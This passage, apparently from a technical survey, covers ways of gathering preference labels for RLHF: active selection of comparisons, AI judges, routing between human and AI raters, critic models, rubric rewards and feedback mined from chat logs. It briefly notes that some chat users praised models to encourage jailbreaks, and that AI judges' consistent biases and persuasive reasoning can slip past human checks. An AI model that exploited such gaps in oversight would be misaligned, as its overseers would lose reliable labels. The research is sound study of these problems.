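The first gradient is the direction to move the weights to make Y more probable. The last term is the usual penalty on drift from a reference copy of the policy, measured here token by token. The new element is ε, a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge".

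Suppose the reward model gives the warm answer to the panicking presenter a 73% chance of beating the blunt one. Without ε, the warm answer gets a push of +0.23 and the blunt one gets −0.23. If ε is 0.05 (an illustrative value), the pushes become +0.28 and −0.18. Two equally good answers would each get +0.05 instead of no push.

The online method depended on this seemingly trivial change. Without the constant, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate postponed the collapse, and going back to a copy saved earlier avoided the damage, but both gave a worse policy than using the constant.

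It is a bit surprising that the constant helps. In the textbook version of this algorithm, adding the same constant to every push has no effect on average, because probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all rise. The benefit must therefore come from the ways in which real training differs from the textbook version. The policy writes only sixteen responses to a prompt, and most of the pairs it learns from are extremes that the reward model picked out. One plausible explanation is that the logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so downward pushes can continue indefinitely, and the lost probability may go to worse text, as with DPO. A small bias towards what the policy already writes would counteract this. The experiment shows only that the constant helps, though, and this explanation is a guess.

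### How much of the saving comes from the questions?

The tenfold saving comes from comparing the full method with the offline method, the weakest of the other three. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, from the independent newsletter The Weekly Salt, notes that the periodic and plain online methods both help but do not match the full method. Fresh responses and continuous updates therefore account for part of the saving, and the choice of questions for another part. A developer who already collects labels in rounds, as Anthropic did in 2022, should expect to save less than tenfold by switching to the full method.

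Some of the information-directed method's improvement over the online method could come from a better reward model rather than from its choice of questions. The other methods use a reward model with a single linear layer on top, which the information-directed method replaces with a small network that has two hidden layers.

The 2024 experiment separates the two effects better because its labels trained only the reward model and its policy never changed. Gemini Nano, a small model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the response the reward model scored highest became the final answer. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared random pairs with several other ways of choosing pairs, using an ensemble of 10 heads and a simulated rater built on Gemini Pro. The best method matched the performance of random pairs at 30,000 labels with roughly a tenth as many. Good questions can therefore greatly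 reduce the number of labels needed, even without continuous updates to the policy.

However, a different rule, double Thompson sampling, performed best. It draws one reward model at random from the ensemble and picks the response that model scores highest, then draws another and does the same. If both picks are the same response, it draws again. The largest-variance rule, which the 2024 paper calls infomax, did very well early on but later fell far behind.

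A made-up example with two reward models and four responses shows how the rules differ.

| Response | Reward from model 1 | Reward from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 |

The models' predictions differ most for C and D, with one giving C a 5% chance of winning and the other 95%. Infomax therefore selects that pair for labeling. But both models rate C and D below A and B, so the label won't help find the best response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, where the predictions are closer, at 62% and 38%.

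Given this result, the 2026 experiment's return to the largest-variance rule is odd, though the rule may suit the new setting better. The 2024 system only needed to find the best of 100 responses, while the 2026 policy also learns from the worst of its sixteen, so identifying bad responses matters too. Bad responses should also become rarer as the policy improves, which leaves fewer useless comparisons for the rule to choose. A direct comparison of the two rules with a changing policy would still be valuable, and this approach may be able to save more than tenfold.

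### The projected 1,000-fold saving

To project further, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed methods:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels and w(n) is the win rate. The win rate is 50%, a tie with the starting policy, when n equals a. The exponent b sets how fast the share of lost comparisons shrinks, since doubling the labels multiplies that share by 2^(−b).

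Write a₁ and b₁ for the information-directed method and a₀ and b₀ for the offline one. If m offline labels give the same win rate as n information-directed labels, then

(m/a₀)^b₀ = (n/a₁)^b₁

Solving for m and dividing by n gives the saving:

m/n = (a₀/n) × (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀)

So the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₀ − 1). If the exponents were equal, it would stay the same however many labels a developer bought. Going from 20,000 labels to a million is a 50-fold increase, and the projected saving grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. This requires

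b₁/b₀ = 1 + ln 100 / ln 50 ≈ 2.2

The published figures are rounded, so this ratio is approximate. It fixes everything else about the projection.

| Information-directed labels | Saving | Offline labels for the same win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 1 | 2,800 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 66 | 6.6 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 10 million | 15,000 | 150 billion |

Only the second row is close to what the team measured. The row for a million labels extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as there were prompts in the pool. That row's saving is also sensitive to small errors in the ratio of exponents. If the saving at 20,000 labels is still 10, the saving at a million is about 430 when the true ratio is 10% lower and about 2,300 when it is 10% higher.

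The shape of the curve is a bigger problem. The formula assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, which would require the simulated rater to be certain of its choice on every prompt. Many prompts have an obvious short answer that the starting policy already gives, so the win rate on those prompts stays near 50%. In the 2024 experiment, every method's curve appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity, but still suggested that the saving might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. If both curves level off at the same height, the saving in labels stops meaning much, because beyond some point neither method is improving.

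Even if the projection is right, the 1,000-fold figure makes the improvement sound larger than it is. Suppose, using invented values, that both methods win 75% of comparisons at the measured point and b₀ is 0.1. With a million labels, the information-directed method would win 89% and the offline method 79%. Ten points is a good improvement, but the factor is 1,000 because the offline curve is so flat that the offline method would need a billion labels to reach 89%.

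### What the simulation leaves out

A simulated rater supplied the labels in this experiment and also scored the results, and no person judged anything. The prompts are private, and the paper gives too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the runs.

The simulated labels were probably no cleaner than human labels. The 2024 simulator worked in the same way, and it chose the same response only about 62% of the time when given the same pair twice, while InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. But the simulator's choices vary only when two responses have similar scores, whereas people also make mistakes because they misread long answers.

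The questions may suit people quite well. Unlike small-gap rules, the largest-variance rule favours responses that differ in substance, which should be easier to tell apart.

A more practical difficulty is the wait for human labels. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and the models can't update until each batch is labeled. If a crowd of raters returns each batch within an hour, the run takes 13 days around the clock, with expensive processors idle for most of that time. Larger batches or responses from a slightly outdated model would reduce the waiting, but would require an unknown number of extra labels.

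The paper highlights a maths problem about how far someone walked. The offline policy set up the right equations but made an algebra error and answered that none of the options was correct, while the information-directed policy reached the answer, 50 km. A program could have checked that answer without a human rater. The saving in labels could be larger or smaller on questions of taste, where human labels matter most.

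### Why it worked here and not elsewhere

The tenfold saving conflicts less than it seems to with the null result of Oh and colleagues. Their random baseline was already online, so they tested only the benefit of choosing questions over asking random ones, not the benefit of continuous updating.

The experiments differ on that step. Oh and colleagues used DPO, which has no separate reward model, with smaller policies and 10,000 examples per task, and they trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Their rule favoured pairs with large predicted gaps, which is nearly the opposite of looking for disagreement. If every head confidently predicts the same result for a pair, that pair gets a top score under the gap rule but has a variance of almost zero.

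Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was far from competitive. This suggests that the lack of a reward model was one reason for the null result, since a reward model can also judge responses that no rater has seen.

No one seems to have replicated the DeepMind experiment, but an independent study helps to narrow down the explanation. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) combines an ensemble of reward models with a policy trained by DPO. For each prompt, the policy generates 20 responses and each reward model votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are scattered, the prompt goes to the rater; otherwise, the ensemble supplies the label. The ensemble's labels train the policy but never the reward models, which would otherwise be trained on their own errors.

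The table compares AERO with ordinary online DPO, which collects feedback on two random responses to every prompt. Scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose judge was not used in training.

| Model | Online DPO, end of training | AERO, first checkpoint | AERO, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.85 (64,000 labels) | 13.55 (6,800 labels) | 15.32 (31,500 labels) |
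| Llama-3-8B | 40.47 (38,400 labels) | 40.60 (6,600 labels) | 44.39 (18,300 labels) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.81 (64,000 labels) | 9.95 (5,700 labels) | 11.71 (27,300 labels) |

On the first two models, AERO matched online DPO's final score with between a sixth and a ninth of the labels. The result on the third model is less clear, because online DPO had reached 10.16 at an earlier checkpoint and then declined. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the exact ratios aren't reliable. SEA, an older method that also uses an ensemble, finished with scores close to AERO's on both Llama models but needed about 1.5 times as many labels or more.

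Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the prompts for the rater at random, keeping their share and everything else the same. Across three runs, the average win rate was lower at every number of labels, so choosing prompts by disagreement helped beyond the benefit of letting the ensemble label the rest. But the rater was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, so a label could settle every disagreement. With people, some of those labels would be close to random.

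AERO trains its policy with DPO, and its models are about the same size as those in the null result, so neither DPO nor small scale is enough to explain why selection failed there. The more likely causes are the gap rule and the lack of a separate reward model to measure uncertainty and label extra pairs. It is still unclear whether the advantage would hold with human raters. Testing this would not be very expensive, because 20,000 human labels for each of the online and information-directed methods would cost about $12,000 in total at 30 cents a label, plus computing.

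## Dividing the judging between people and AI

AERO's reward models could label the prompts they agreed on, but they first had to learn from the rater. A general-purpose language model can judge responses from written instructions alone. It is also much cheaper than a human rater. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that of an AI preference at under a cent.

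An AI judge can replace people completely, or it can label the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. It can also point out possible mistakes to a person who then decides, or apply criteria that people wrote in advance.

### Replacing people altogether

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human rater, and the rest of the training stays the same. Anthropic introduced the term in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method that trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human and AI labels.

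Their judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. It read instructions, a prompt and two responses, wrote out its reasoning, and then answered "1" or "2". The team recorded the probability of each answer, which gave graded labels such as 60/40 instead of a single choice. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a much smaller policy.

Human judges preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the figures to 59% and 61%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When judges compared the two policies directly, they had no clear preference. They rated 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels and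 64% for the starting model.

This is a surprisingly good result, because the reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately. They were right 74% of the time on summaries and 68% on helpful dialogue, compared with 79% and 76% for those trained on human labels. As with the larger reward models tested by Ivison and colleagues, better prediction didn't produce a better policy.

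Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI estimate is based on GPT-4's prices at the time and covers two readings of an 830-token prompt, with 61 tokens of reasoning each time. The human estimate is based on a commercial rate of 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words for a post and two summaries. By Lambert's figures, AI labels have since become at least six times cheaper, while the price of human labels has not fallen.

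Even when the judge was the same size as the policy, the trained policy beat the starting model 68% of the time. The win rate rose to 74% when this judge scored every response directly during training, without a reward model. Direct scoring avoids relying on a reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy changes, but it requires a call to the judge for every response.

### Noise and bias

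The judge read each pair twice, once in each order, because its choice depended partly on which response came first. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest model did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Averaging the two readings cancels this bias. Few other biases are this easy to correct, because researchers have to know about a bias before they can cancel it.

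Asking the judge more often doesn't improve its agreement with people. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how varied the explanations were.

Lambert describes human data as high-noise and low-bias, while AI judges tend to be low-noise and high-bias. Suppose one answer is clearly better than another, but raters pick the wrong one 16% of the time at random. The reward model still learns to score the better answer higher, by ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66 points. If an AI judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to give longer answers a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. A million more labels from this judge would make the reward model's estimate of that bonus more precise without removing it, and the policy would learn to pad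 its answers.

Cheap AI labels are most useful when the AI judge's mistakes are random, because someone other than the judge has to find mistakes that follow a pattern.

### Letting a reward model look for the mistakes

*RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, is a method from Microsoft for sending people only the pairs that an AI judge has probably labelled wrongly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a cycle with five steps:

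1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses, following a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the team takes the score of the response that GPT-4o chose and subtracts the score of the one it rejected.
3. The team sorts the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right, and a gap near or below zero suggests that it may be wrong. Two sharp bends in the sorted curve serve as rough boundaries.
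4. The team reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. If the upper bend is at +2, for example, it reverses every label with a gap below −2. People then label pairs starting from that point.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with larger gaps. The cycle then starts again from the scoring in step 2.

A reward model can disagree with labels it was trained on because it learns patterns that hold across the whole dataset. If GPT-4o labels the clearer summary as better in thousands of pairs and the muddled one as better in a few, the reward model learns to reward clarity and gives the muddled summaries low scores despite their labels.

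To save more labels, the team ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset. The final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset, and the team used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on the result. One dataset covered helpful and harmless dialogue (161,000 training pairs), and the other covered summaries of Reddit posts (93,000). People labelled about 9,700 of the dialogue pairs (6%) and 6,500 of the summary pairs (7%). This raised agreement with the human labels in a separate test set from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries.

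The table shows how often each policy beat a model trained only to imitate good answers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used for training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

On these figures, RLTHF did better than full human labelling with about a fifteenth of the labels. But the "human" labels came from existing datasets, not from people labelling for this experiment, and the team altered them first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's scores. This changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels.

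RLTHF altered the original labels to match those of a reward model trained on the full dataset. The change was reasonable because the original labels contain many mistakes, and DPO did better with the altered ones, scoring 55.7 instead of 51.0 on dialogue. But it also made the human rater perfectly consistent, and each of the 6% of labels that RLTHF collected from the rater therefore contained some information from the other 94%. Real raters make mistakes, probably more of them on the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, and the method repeats each mistake four times.

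It is also unclear how much the targeting contributed. In a separate test on dialogue, with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. When the team dropped two steps, repeating the human labels and discarding doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, even though people still labelled the targeted pairs. With no human labels, it reached 75.7%. The random baseline in the table apparently lacked both steps, so it isn't a fair test of choosing pairs at random, which might do much better with them.

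### Mistakes that look like agreement

RLTHF is good at finding scattered mistakes, but it will miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o favours longer summaries throughout, the reward model learns that longer is better. It then agrees with GPT-4o on those pairs by a large gap, so no person reviews them. A policy built on a similar model may share the bias, in which case neither the judge's labels nor the policy's outputs will reveal it.

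The method does have people check pairs with large gaps before the cycle begins, but they look at fewer than 0.1% of the data, which is at most 161 pairs for the dialogue dataset. This could expose a judge that applies the wrong criteria, but probably not one that slightly overrates long answers.

Other methods use the AI judge's confidence to decide what people see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with human raters, who checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. The team ran the AI judge 50 times on each sentence, and each time it searched the web and gave a verdict. The most common verdict became the label, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence.

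The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, though a range of other thresholds also helped.

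A broader test was much less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini questions on factual knowledge, long documents, science and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and routing questions by confidence raised this by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%. Perfect routing would have added the 8.9% of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

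On the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. A question that is hard for an AI judge may also be hard for people, so low AI confidence doesn't necessarily mean that a person would do better. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, takes a more useful approach and predicts which instances benefit from a human label. To learn to predict this, a method needs some items that both people and AI have judged.

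Both experiments used questions with right answers. Jain and colleagues point out that when the question is which answer people prefer, people's judgement is the standard by definition. Human labels are therefore more valuable on matters of taste, although any single rater's choice is still a noisy estimate of what most people would choose.

### When routing pays

Suppose a developer has N pairs to label. An AI judge labels all of them at a price of a each, because its verdicts determine which ones people see. People relabel a share h at a price of p each, and also check m randomly chosen pairs as an audit. The total is

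cost = N × a + h × N × p + m × p

If an AI label costs 1 cent and a human label costs $1, labeling 100,000 pairs with AI costs $1,000. Having people label 6% of the pairs adds $6,000, and a human audit of 1,000 pairs adds $1,000, for a total of $8,000. Having people label every pair would cost $100,000.

The saving over full human labelling is obvious. Whether to spend the extra $6,000 on people depends on how much better they are on the pairs they receive. If people are right with probability A and the AI judge with probability B on those pairs, then

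price of each extra correct label = p / (A − B)

In a later round of the DeepMind experiment, single raters without help were right 69.3% of the time on the 280 sentences, 8.8 percentage points better than the AI. At that rate, each extra correct label takes about 11 human labels and costs $11. The majority votes used for the main result took an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and were 10.8 points better than the AI, so each extra correct label took about 51 ratings, or two hours of work. For GPT-5-mini's hardest questions, A − B is negative, so paying people would make the labels worse.

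The same $11 would buy at least 1,100 more AI labels. If the judge's mistakes are random, the extra labels are probably the better purchase because the reward model can average the mistakes out, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, the extra labels will repeat it. Routing pairs to people is worth paying for when people are clearly better on those pairs and more AI labels wouldn't correct the errors. A judge's confidence is least likely to reveal errors of this kind.

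This is why the audit has to be random, and has to include pairs about which the judge is confident. It also needs careful reading, because auditors make mistakes too. If the AI is wrong with probability q and the auditor with probability e, independently of each other, then

disagreement = q × (1 − e) + e × (1 − q)

If an AI judge is wrong on 10% of pairs and a human judge is wrong on 16%, the two disagree on 23% of pairs. But they would disagree on 16% even if the AI were perfect. An audit of 1,000 pairs could estimate the AI's error rate as 10%, give or take about 4 points. For a subset of 100 pairs, such as those about medicine, the margin would be 12 points, which is too wide to be very useful.

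A more direct check for a known bias is to compare the judge's choices with people's. If people pick the longer answer in 52% of audited pairs and the judge picks it in 65%, the judge probably favors length too much. Neither check works if people share the bias, and crowdworkers often prefer long answers.

Audit labels may also help correct the bias in AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees about how well the result recovers people's preferences.

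### Help that misleads

People can also judge better with an AI assistant. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Critiques are hard to judge if nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT on the rankings with the usual reward model and PPO.

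CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique were more thorough than those who worked alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself. They reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did, so their main contribution was removing false alarms.

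McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The difference is partly because reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, and some may have been too easily persuaded. The team didn't test whether a policy trained on the improved labels would be better, because it would have cost too much. They warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases.

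*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises the related concern that raters may always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive answer. Jain and colleagues measured this by showing different groups of raters different parts of their AI judge's output. When the judge's verdict was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, and overall they were no more accurate.

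Showing raters just the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's opinion, was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy. These raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, slightly above the 61.5% for raters without help. With this assistance and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since the raters with assistance came from the same pool as those in the earlier rounds and were working later. In a final round, raters without assistance had improved so much that routing reached 90.3%. Showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who keeps the same raters for months should therefore retest the assistance from time to time.

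Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so they were mostly copying good suggestions. Splitting questions into parts and giving people the uncertain parts helped with long documents but made no difference when the task was to detect deception. The parts covered what a conversation was about and presumably missed whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

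Warning raters may not be enough. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who corrected an AI's labels on tables of emissions data. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Annotators who saw the AI make mistakes on the first three screens were no more careful on the next seven than those who saw it label accurately. A developer can't count on raters to notice for themselves that an assistant is unreliable.

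### Criteria that people write once

A rubric lists what a good response to a particular prompt should do. An AI judge can apply it to every response the policy writes to that prompt, whereas an expert's comparison of two responses labels only those two. Rubrics also go out of date more slowly than comparisons, because they describe a good response instead of ranking an older model's attempts.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. In one version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets divided by the total weight:

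reward = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid correcting the acidosis too fast. The table shows their rubric and training weights applied to an invented answer that recommends the full 780.

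| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's details accurately | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | Yes |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

An answer that recommends five times the intended dose receives a reward of 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. If every response in a GRPO group makes this mistake, training will favour the one that explains the wrong dose best. A more cautious design would cap the score of any response that fails an essential criterion.

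The version that worked best gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one score out of 10, so the judge can treat a dangerous mistake as more than a lost point. Compared with using a judge that scored responses out of 10 without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The science result is more independent because GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the HealthBench answers.

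AI models wrote the main rubrics from reference answers, so the phrase "written by experts" needs some qualification. A smaller experiment on 3,500 HealthBench prompts compared AI-written rubrics with rubrics written by doctors.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
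| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8 |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The doctors' rubrics did no better than the AI's, even though the test used criteria written by doctors. But when the AI had no good answer to work from, its rubrics were about as useful as showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric. It may therefore be enough for an expert to write or approve one good answer and let a model write the rubric.

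Rubrics also reduce the need for an expensive judge. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size better at recognising the answer that practitioners had approved, and that the smallest judges improved most. Asking human raters narrower questions has a similar effect. A judge's preference for long answers has less influence when it checks whether a response "mentions a dose of about 150 units" than when it is told to "rate this response", although rubrics don't remove the judge's biases.

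Rubrics can be useful even when software can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining rewards from rubrics with rewards from software checks worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in maths, which a check of the final answer would miss.

Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used the same general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information, because the criteria missed what mattered in each case. The expert work therefore still grows with the number of prompts, though not with the number of responses. None of the methods in the study learned from ordinary preference labels, which record people's choices between answers, so nobody yet knows whether an hour of a doctor's time is better spent on reference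 answers or on comparisons.

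## Learning from conversations people were already having

All the methods so far require paying people to judge, write or check, but users of chat models already comment on the answers they get. Suppose the panicking presenter gets the blunt answer and replies, "I know that, I'm just really nervous." The developer now has evidence that the answer was poor and a hint about what to change, without hiring anyone or interrupting the user to ask for a rating.

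To train on user feedback in conversations, a developer first has to find the messages that contain it among many ordinary requests. The simplest approach is to record only whether the user approved or complained. Details of what the user wanted changed carry more information but are harder to use to update the model.

### Finding feedback in chat logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched for feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One author read 300 conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. The table gives the counts, with invented examples from a user who had asked for a three-line summary.

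| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Summarise this in three lines" | 37 |
| Asks for something missing | "Does that include the appendix?" | 24 |
| Points out a mistake and how to fix it | "No, three lines, not three paragraphs" | 18 |
| Points out a mistake | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Approves or says thanks | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Complaints outnumbered thanks by ten to one. This isn't surprising, because correcting a model may get the user a better answer and thanking it gets them nothing.

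Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They reported that about 45% of follow-up messages were complaints, corrections, repeats or praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups. Nearly half of those follow-ups came from the fifth turn or later, where complaints are most common, which explains part of the difference. Different definitions of feedback probably explain the rest. Liu and colleagues treat a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first plot fell short, but a satisfied user could also ask for that as a next step.

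The sorting is also difficult for language models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues described the five types to Mixtral, an open model, and had it search the conversations they had already labelled. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. They then ran it on the 334,000 conversations that had at least one follow-up and extracted about 174,000 examples. If the same share is correct, about 75,000 of these are genuine, which is still a lot of feedback to get without paying raters. Liu and colleagues got better results with GPT-4o-mini and a prompt containing worked examples, but the model still correctly classified only 55% of follow-ups as complaints, approval or neither.

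*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs from WildChat conversations in which users complain, correct the model or ask for a revision. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), this selection keeps about 3% of WildChat, or roughly 20,000 conversations. Users express some dissatisfaction in more than half of them.

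### Rewarding approval

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models to imitate 8,448 responses that users had approved of. A human judge preferred the trained models to the starting ones 69% to 82% of the time. But the starting models had been trained only to predict text, so almost any decent chat answers would have improved them. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the users' approval from the effect of training on chat answers.

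A developer who rewards every response that users praised will also reward some harmful ones. Liu and colleagues found that, in both LMSYS and WildChat, the prompts whose responses drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the LMSYS prompts were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the users were praising the model to encourage it.

Complaints look more trustworthy. They do not seem to be mainly reactions to a model refusing a request, since refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

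### Using what the complaint says

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints is useful. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer to the original request. In one version, it saw the request, the old answer and the complaint, and in the other it saw only the request. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answers. As a baseline, they trained with KTO, treating each approval or complaint as a yes/no verdict.

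The table shows results for models trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote to test models, and WildBench has longer and more complex questions from real users. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on both, using different scales.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
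| Polarity only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but much worse scores on WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, it raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score and again lowered both WildBench scores. Mistral got its highest WildBench score from random requests with no feedback, so most of its improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

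Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions closely. They also found that answers written using the complaint suited the original request much less well than answers written without it, which supports this explanation. When a reward model compared the two on LMSYS, the answers that used the complaint won only 19% of the time if the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% if it was also given the complaint.

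Training pairs the improved answer with the original request, which is a problem when the improvement reflects one user's preference. If a user asks for a plot and later wants the y-axis labelled, a model can reasonably learn to label axes. But if the user wants the plot in green, the model learns to produce green plots for people who never mentioned a colour.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to reduce this problem by adding a summary of the user's preferences, which they call a persona, to the prompt during training and later use. They had a language model write each persona from the user's past conversations. The model being trained can then learn to include statistics for a user who keeps asking for them, without giving them to everyone.

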